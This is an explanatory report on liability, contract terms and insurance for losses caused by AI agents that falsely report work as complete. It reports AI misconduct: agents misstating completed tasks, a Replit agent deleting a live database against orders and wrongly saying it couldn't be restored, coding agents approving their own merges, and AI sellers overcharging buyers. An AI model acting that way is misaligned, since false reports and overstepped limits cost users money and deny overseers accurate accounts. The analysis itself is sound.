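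### Consumer law

Consumers often have rights that business buyers lack. In the United Kingdom, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become part of the contract under section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015. This includes statements the consumer takes into account when making decisions about the service after buying it.

A false report of completed work could fit this rule well. Suppose a travel company's AI agent falsely tells a customer that it has reserved a hotel room, and the customer stops looking for one. The customer could argue that the company broke a term of the contract, without having to prove that it was careless. The customer could then ask the company to perform the service properly or reduce the price. A court would first have to accept that the agent made the statement on the company's behalf, but the reasoning in *Moffatt* supports that.

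Regulators can also act for many consumers at once. In February 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The case was about advertising, and a regulator is more likely to pursue a vendor that advertises its agent's reports as reliable than one whose agent misled a single customer.

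### Product liability

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this liability to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states have to bring it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from that date.

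The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The defendant can be the company that developed the agent or one that sells it under its own brand. The supplier of a defective component can also be liable, which could include a model provider.

Most losses from false reports fall outside the Directive for three reasons:

- **Claimants.** Only natural persons have a right to compensation, so a company can't claim for its own losses.
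- **Losses.** The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Pure economic loss doesn't qualify by itself. The Directive also excludes property used exclusively for work, and data used for work even some of the time.
- **Defects.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. As the European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble, fitness for use is not the test. An agent that skips ten files may be useless for an audit without being unsafe.

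A false report could still lead to a valid claim. Suppose someone asks a personal agent to copy family photographs to a backup drive and then delete the originals. The agent never makes the copy, but reports that it did and deletes the originals. The owner has lost private data and could argue that a safe product would have confirmed the copy first. The Directive wouldn't cover the files if they were a freelancer's work for a client, and it would provide little or no compensation if the owner could restore the photographs at no cost.

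The vendor might object that a status report is only information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. The owner could reply that the agent is software and that its actions destroyed the photographs.

The Directive's rules on evidence would help such a claimant. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which would presumably include the transcript. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The vendor can't use its contract to exclude liability to the injured person, though a court may reduce the compensation if that person was partly at fault. Many victims of false reports need these rules, but most of them can't use the Directive.

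ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026, that customers who give an agent their banking credentials will bear any resulting losses. This is the bank's position, not a court ruling, but the Directive wouldn't help those customers recover the money from the agent's vendor.

The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), a discussion with European Parliament member Brando Benifei, covers the gaps this left. Lawmakers disagree about whether to revive the idea, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the United Kingdom, strict product liability generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, though the Law Commission is reviewing the rules.

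The table shows how these rules might apply to four losses.

| Loss | Most promising claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's staff spend hours repairing work reported as done | Contract, against the vendor | What the vendor promised, and proof of the hours |
| A customer pays an overdraft fee while waiting for a refund that the agent never issued | Negligent misrepresentation, against the deploying firm | Proof that the firm was careless |
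| A person loses family photographs after a false report of a backup | EU product liability, against the vendor | Proof that the agent was unsafe |
| An investor relies on a false report that a firm passed on | Negligent misrepresentation, against the firm | Whether the firm took responsibility towards the investor |

### Who paid in two real disputes

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding-tools company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him he couldn't restore the data by returning to an earlier version. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data.

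Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and promised Lemkin a refund. He also announced safeguards, including the automatic separation of test databases from live ones. Replit therefore gave up some revenue and paid for the engineering work. But a refund of fees doesn't compensate Lemkin for the time he spent investigating and recovering the data.

The deletion and the false statement caused different losses. Because Lemkin tested the claim about recovery, it caused him little beyond worry and delay. If he had believed it and rebuilt the database by hand, he would have lost far more time, and he would probably have needed a contract claim to recover the value of that time. The new EU rules wouldn't have helped even if they had applied, because this was professional data and he got it back.

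The second dispute concerned errors in a finished report, not an agent's status report. Deloitte Australia had charged a government department about A$440,000 to review a system that penalises welfare recipients. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of generative AI, and in October 2025 it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

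As the deploying firm, Deloitte answered to its client for the report, just as Air Canada answered to Moffatt. The refund was only partial, and the department maintained that the report's recommendations hadn't changed. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, had found many of the errors, but he had no contract with Deloitte and so no obvious way to charge it for the time he spent checking.

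Both companies returned fees after embarrassing publicity, so an ordinary customer with the same complaint might receive less. Going to court is rarely realistic for small losses. The middle estimate of the cost of dealing with one false report was $40.08, while the tribunal fees alone in *Moffatt* were C$125. That case took 15 months from the first refund request to the decision.

### Does liability make sellers honest?

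Experiments on credence goods suggest that liability can keep buyers in a market without stopping sellers from cheating them in other ways. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (September 2025), each market had four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had a small or a big problem and couldn't tell which. A cheap treatment solved only the small problem, and an expensive one solved either. Under the liability rule, sellers had to solve the buyer's problem but could still charge the higher price for the cheap treatment.

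When Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both buyer and seller, buyers approached sellers only when the liability rule applied, and then all of them did. Between 44% and 50% of human buyers approached an AI seller when there were no protections, compared with about 77% under liability.

The AI sellers in the human markets had instructions to maximise their own earnings, and they overcharged whenever they could. In the basic version, they listed the cheap treatment at 4 units and the expensive one at 8. Under liability, they gave buyers with small problems the cheap treatment and charged them 8. A solved problem was worth 10 units, so these buyers kept 2, barely more than the 1.6 they would have had outside the market.

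Human sellers under the same rule produced about the same total gain as the AI sellers, but more of it went to buyers. Buyers in a group earned an average of 10.1 units from human sellers and 7.6 from the AI sellers. Similarly, an agent vendor that had to finish every incomplete task could still charge for more computation than the task needed.

Erlei and Meub (2026) ran similar simulations with GPT-5.1 in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. One-off markets again mostly failed without liability. When the same agents traded for 16 rounds, most buyers entered as prices fell, but sellers that weren't instructed to consider others kept cheating.

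The rule in these experiments was also much stronger than real liability. The software prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved, so buyers never had to notice a fault, prove it or pay a lawyer. Erlei and Meub point out that fraud and negligence are often impossible to prove in real markets. An undetected false report is an extreme case of this, because the buyer doesn't know there is anything to claim for.

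### Should the vendor or the user be liable?

The case for vendor liability rests mainly on the vendor's control over the agent. The vendor can often prevent false reports at the lowest cost, and if it had to pay for them, it would have a reason to check reports against the transcript even when doing so reduced its fees. It could also spread the cost of rare, large losses across all its customers.

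The case for making users liable is that losses depend heavily on how people use the agent. Suppose a vendor had to compensate users for every false report from the agent that often overclaims. Users would have little reason to check, so 16 false reports in every 100 tasks would cause losses. The vendor would have to add $32 to the price of a task for users who lose $200 per false report, and $800 for users who lose $5,000. If it had equal numbers of each and couldn't tell them apart, it would have to charge everyone an extra $416 per task. Users with little at stake would leave, and the price would rise for the rest.

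Users also decide which systems an agent can reach and whether to keep backups. Full compensation would give them less reason to limit access and keep backups, the same moral hazard that arises when the vendor bears none of the loss.

This objection is much weaker when the victim is the deploying firm's customer. The customer didn't choose the agent, can't see its records and usually has no contract with the vendor. Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. The firm would compensate its customer and could then try to recover the money from the vendor.

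It makes sense to divide liability between the vendor and the firm according to what each could have checked. The vendor should be liable for a claim that the agent's transcript contradicts, such as a report of tests that never ran. The firm should bear more of the loss if it gave the agent unnecessary access to a live database or ignored a warning that the work was incomplete. This would require both sides to keep reliable records. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* predicts that such records will be central to disputes over AI.

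## Which contract terms and insurance can move the cost?

Standard business terms leave nearly all the cost of a false report with the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models and agents, so their terms affect both vendors that build on their models and firms that use their agents directly.

### What the standard terms leave with the customer

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers have to judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. They also acknowledge that they shouldn't rely on factual statements in outputs "without independently checking their accuracy". That covers a statement like "I ran the tests" in an agent's status report. A customer who accepts the report unchecked has ignored a warning in the contract, which weakens any later argument that relying on the report was reasonable.

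OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of outputs. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, an archive record, shows that the January 2026 version keeps the main limits on refunds and liability. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated on November 13, make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf, for reviewing those actions and for any purchases the agents make.

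| Cost | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Customer evaluates outputs and checks factual statements | Customer evaluates outputs and reviews agents' actions |
| Rework | No promise that outputs are complete or free of errors | No promise that outputs are accurate or that OpenAI will correct defects |
| Wasted computation | Customer pays for all use on its account | Customer pays for use, and fees are generally non-refundable |
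| Undetected loss | No liability for lost profits, business or data; a cap on other losses | No liability for indirect losses, including lost profits; a cap on other losses |

OpenAI and Anthropic both cap their liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's liability clause has no such exception, although it applies only as far as the law permits.

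The cap can be much smaller than the loss. The agent described earlier falsely reports 16 of every 100 tasks as done. If each run costs $5 and each accepted false report costs $500, a customer who accepts all 16 pays $500 in fees and loses $8,000. A cap equal to the fees would cover a sixteenth of that loss, even if no exclusions applied.

OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation stated that every status report lists the tests the agent ran, a customer who received a false list might have a claim. Without a statement that specific, the promise is little help to the customer.

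The terms can also make a customer pay OpenAI. Suppose a shop builds a customer-service agent on OpenAI's models, the agent falsely confirms a refund, and a shopper sues OpenAI. The shop has agreed to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims related to the shop's application, a promise called an indemnity. OpenAI and Anthropic also indemnify their customers, but only for claims about intellectual property.

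Providers have a reason to limit their liability. If they accepted full liability and charged every customer the same price, customers with little at stake would pay for everyone else's risks.

### Clauses that change the default

A buyer with enough bargaining power can ask for different terms. Each of these clauses helps with a particular cost and has its own requirements.

| Clause | Cost it can reduce for the buyer | What it needs in order to work |
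|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests run by the buyer | Wasted computation and rework | Tests the agent hasn't seen, and enough time to run them |
| Access to transcripts | Verification | A complete record that the agent can't alter |
| Payment held back | Wasted computation | A fee that the buyer hasn't already paid |
| Free re-performance | Rework | A definition of "complete" and a deadline |
| Service credits | Wasted computation | A trigger that includes false reports as well as outages |
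| Indemnity | Claims from the buyer's own customers | Wording that goes beyond intellectual property |
| Higher cap for false status statements | Undetected loss | An exception to the list of excluded losses |

Contracts often set a time limit for acceptance tests, after which the buyer's silence counts as approval. That may suit a project with one delivery a month. A firm that receives hundreds of agent reports a week could end up accepting most of them by default, so it needs a longer period or a rule that only explicit approval counts.

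A buyer cannot withhold payment after paying, and both Anthropic and OpenAI can require customers to buy credits in advance. Customers who pay OpenAI by invoice have 30 days to dispute a bill, which is too short if a false report comes to light after three months.

The phrase "service credit" also needs care because its meaning varies. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), it includes money the customer has paid in advance. In many other technology contracts, it means compensation for poor service, usually a discount on a later bill. Such compensation may not cover overclaiming. *TokenBank* (2026), a paper from Nexilume Research, describes how Amazon bases credits for its Bedrock AI service on availability and on what the customer paid. An agent that responds promptly but falsely reports a task as done still counts as available, so the customer may receive no credit.

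Firms need access to transcripts for long enough that losses have time to appear. OpenAI generally deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the agreement ending, so a firm that changes vendors should export its transcripts first. Otherwise, it may discover a false report after the best evidence has been deleted.

Raising the liability cap doesn't help with a loss that the contract excludes. If an agent falsely reports that a payments fix is live and the firm loses $100,000 in profit, a $1 million cap doesn't help if the contract excludes lost profits. A clause covering false reports has to change both the cap and the exclusion. It could apply only to statements that the transcript contradicts, so that the vendor doesn't become liable for every bug.

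A negotiated clause can also conflict with the standard terms. OpenAI's service terms override the customer's main agreement if the two conflict, and they make the user responsible for agents' actions. A buyer that negotiates compensation for false reports should therefore get OpenAI's written agreement that the clause takes priority. A negotiated change to Anthropic's terms takes effect only if both sides sign it.

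### What counts as complete?

Most of these clauses depend on the definition of completion. The wrong-repository case, in which an agent pushed merged code to the main project instead of a contributor's fork, shows how much the wording matters. A vague clause might read:

> The task is complete when the agent has merged the changes, passed all tests and reported that the pull request is up to date.

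A precise one might read:

> The task is complete when (1) the pull request named in the order points to the version containing the merged changes, (2) the pull request shows no conflicts, and (3) that version has passed the agreed tests. The code-hosting service's records, not the agent's report, determine whether conditions 1 and 2 are met.

The details that Yang and colleagues recorded make it possible to apply both clauses.

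| Condition | When the agent reported "Done" | After the final push |
|---|---|---|
| Vague clause: merged, tested and reported | Met | Met |
| Precise clause: pull request points to the merged version | Not met | Met |
| Precise clause: no conflicts | Not met | Met |
| Precise clause: agreed tests passed | Met | Met |

Under the vague clause, the vendor could charge for the task at the first "Done" and again for the repair. Under the precise clause, the work would still be incomplete, so a vendor that had promised to redo the work for free would have to pay for the second and third pushes. The user would still have to notice the problem, unless the contract also required the vendor to check the pull request's page before reporting completion.

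A definition also has to cover the whole job. In another case from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form and the code behind it, ran a successful build and reported "All changes are in place", but separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used text boxes. If a clause required only "a dropdown on the page", both sides would have room to argue, which listing every control would prevent.

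The contract should also specify who can accept the work. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology start-up where coding agents used the same accounts as people. Agents gave the required approval for 71 merges into the main branch, but the platform recorded these approvals the same way as a person's. A vendor could point to such a record as proof of acceptance. The buyer can prevent this by naming the people who may approve work and giving them accounts that agents can't use. Each approval should also apply to only one exact version, because six merges elsewhere in the start-up's repository relied on out-of-date approvals.

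Precise definitions take time to write. If an engineer spends ten hours at $100 an hour on a definition that the firm reuses for 1,000 similar tasks, the definition costs $1 a task. For a single task that costs $5 to run, it would make more sense to look at the result than to write a definition.

### Which clause is worth most?

In the earlier cost example, a user who checks every "done" report from the agent that often overclaims bears $4,784 in costs per 100 tasks. The table shows how much each of four clauses could save that user.

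| Clause | Saving per 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Refund of a $5 run for each false report the user catches | $72 |
| Compensation for false reports that get past the user's checks | Up to $800 |
| Free completion of every task that the user knows is unfinished | $1,104 |
| Vendor compares every report with its transcript before sending it | $1,956 |

The last figure assumes that the vendor's check is as accurate as FaithDetector, the tool built by Yang and colleagues, and that the user then checks only flagged reports. The savings overlap, so they can't be added together. The compensation figure also assumes that the user eventually discovers every loss.

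The transcript check is worth the most because it reduces the $2,880 the user spends on checking. Refunds and compensation don't reduce that cost. The transcript check would cost the vendor only about $192, so a buyer may find it easier to negotiate than free completion, which could require the vendor to pay people to finish the work. A vendor that charges for each "done" report could still resist it.

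### Escrow and collateral

A buyer can also have a third party hold the fee in escrow until the work is complete. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents. The user and the agent's provider sign an agreement that defines the task, the fee, the deadline and the test for completion, and the user then puts the fee into escrow. An evaluator compares the result with the agreement, and the fee goes to the provider or back to the user.

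Escrow is enough if the user has only the fee at stake. When the agent handles the user's money, the standard adds an underwriter, which covers specified losses for a premium. The underwriter can require the provider to post collateral, which the provider forfeits if a covered failure occurs.

In Hua and colleagues' example, a user wants an agent to change US$10 into Canadian dollars. The provider asks for a $2 fee, and the underwriter charges a $0.20 premium and requires $1 in collateral. A bank receipt serves as evidence of the exchange. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the user can go ahead without cover and bear the whole risk.

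The premium in their model is:

premium = estimated chance of failure × money not covered by collateral × (1 + loading)

The loading is the underwriter's margin for running costs, risk and profit. If a $1,000 transaction has a 15% chance of failure and collateral covers half the money, a 10% loading gives a premium of $82.50.

Hua and colleagues tested the design on 5,000 simulated transactions. With no loading, users bought cover for 44.6% of transactions and average losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost money. A 10% loading made the underwriter solvent. At a 100% loading, users bought cover for only 12.6% of transactions, and average losses fell by only 24%.

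The simulation assumes that everyone learns the true outcome after each transaction. With a real agent, the evaluator has to find it out, which is the hardest part of dealing with overclaims. In the wrong-repository case, an evaluator would have released the fee if it accepted the agent's word, and returned it if it opened the pull request. Either way, escrow would not have paid for the user's time.

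False reports could also cause the underwriter large losses. When it added no loading to its premiums and mistook every risky transaction for a safe one, cover was so cheap that users bought it for 82% of transactions, and the underwriter ended with a loss of 67,483 in the simulation's currency. An underwriter that estimated risk from agents' success reports would make the same kind of mistake.

*TokenBank* describes a platform that offers several financial contracts for AI services. One is protection against service failures. A model provider sets aside a reserve, and customers pay a fee for cover. Automated probes detect an outage, and request logs identify the customers it affected. Compensation then follows a formula:

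compensation = the lower of the claim limit and rate × (recorded cost − deductible)

With a recorded cost of $100, a $10 deductible and an 80% rate, the formula gives $72. If the limit is $50, the customer gets $50 in credit for future services, not cash. A reviewer approves the claim unless it is small enough for automatic approval.

Nobody in this process judges whether the agent's work is correct. The logs can show that a request went through, but not that the answer was true. In one of the paper's studies, 925 of 930 calls to the model returned a response, but only one of 70 retail tasks succeeded. Some of the other 69 failed because the researchers had limited funds or introduced faults. Even so, insurance based on failed calls would miss most failures of this kind. TokenBank also uses collateral in its contracts on future prices, but that collateral secures payment if prices move, not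 completion of an agent's work.

Neither scheme has been shown to work in ordinary commerce. Hua and colleagues published an open specification and a simulation. The TokenBank team made real model calls and transfers, but they used research accounts and had no commercial revenue or supplier invoices.

### Insurance for AI failures

Insurance can cover a loss that is too large for a vendor or a firm to bear alone. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, which lets a vendor back a guarantee that its system will meet a defined standard. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for losses when an AI system's performance falls far below an agreed level.

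A policy of this kind needs a performance measure that counts false reports, and it compares the system with a starting level. If an agent falsely reports 16 of every 100 tasks as done when the policy begins and still does so a year later, its performance hasn't fallen. The customer may have lost thousands of dollars without triggering the policy.

Some insurers have meanwhile excluded AI from broader policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. These exclusions matter less for overclaiming, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, not wasted time. Professional liability policies, which cover clients' financial losses from faulty services, are more relevant. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broad AI exclusion for these policies, so a consultancy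 that passes on an agent's false report should check its own cover.

Certification could make agents easier to insure. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that combines audits and technical tests with requirements in areas such as security and reliability. An insurer can use the results to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. But a certificate only covers how an agent performed in tests, so a customer can't use it to tell whether a particular report of completed work is true. Certification would help more with overclaiming if the tests included tasks the agent left unfinished and measured how often it reported that they were unfinished.

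Using an economic model, Catalini and colleagues predict that insuring and guaranteeing agents' work will become a valuable business, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". A vendor with millions of transcripts and reliable checks could price the risk better than an outside insurer.

### Can a firm insure wasted labour?

An insurer could pay for the hours a firm spends checking and repairing agents' work, but the firm would rarely gain from buying such cover. Insurance is most useful for large, rare losses, whereas small repairs are common enough for the firm to treat them as a running cost.

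Suppose a firm receives 10,000 reports a year and its users challenge one in ten, as in the earlier estimate. At $40.08 each, those 1,000 cases cost about $40,000. An insurer with a 30% loading would charge about $52,000 to cover them, before adding the expense of processing 1,000 small claims. A deductible of $10,000 per claim would avoid that expense, but the firm would then pay for every case itself.

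Wasted time is as hard to prove to an insurer as to a court. An insured firm would also have less reason to check its agents' reports early, when problems are easy to fix. An insurer could require proof of checking, but gathering it would take up more of the time the firm was trying to save.

Insurance makes much more sense for a rare disaster. If each of the 10,000 reports had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 million loss, the average loss would be $10,000 a year. A $13,000 premium might be worthwhile for a firm that couldn't survive the loss. But thousands of the insurer's customers may use the same model, and if an update makes it report failed backups as successful, they could all file claims at once. *TokenBank* raises the same concern about its reserves when several services fail together.

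### Why small customers rarely get better terms

Negotiation has a fixed cost. A clause that takes 20 hours of legal work at $400 an hour costs $8,000 to negotiate. The clause requiring transcript checks saves $19.56 a task in the example, so the buyer needs about 409 tasks to recover its legal fees. A firm with 50 tasks a year would need more than eight years. The vendor also has to pay its own lawyers and keep track of customers with special terms, so negotiating makes little sense for an account worth a few hundred dollars.

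Even large buyers may not get every change they want. The reseller Carahsoft lists versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for US federal buyers. The federal version of OpenAI's Services Agreement drops the online wording that treats use of the service as acceptance of the contract. But Anthropic's federal terms still make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs. An agency may be able to negotiate further changes.

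Small customers also struggle to enforce the terms they have. Anthropic's customers must try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before either side can take it to arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin. They also give up the right to join a class action, in which many people with similar losses share the cost of one case. Few customers would go to arbitration alone over a $40 repair, even if 10,000 of them had the same complaint.

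A small customer can still keep its own copies of transcripts, limit what an agent can change without approval, and choose a vendor whose standard terms include refunds. It may also benefit from what larger customers negotiate. Only the customer that signed for compensation receives it, but a vendor that has built a transcript check for one large buyer can run the same check for everyone at about $2 a report.
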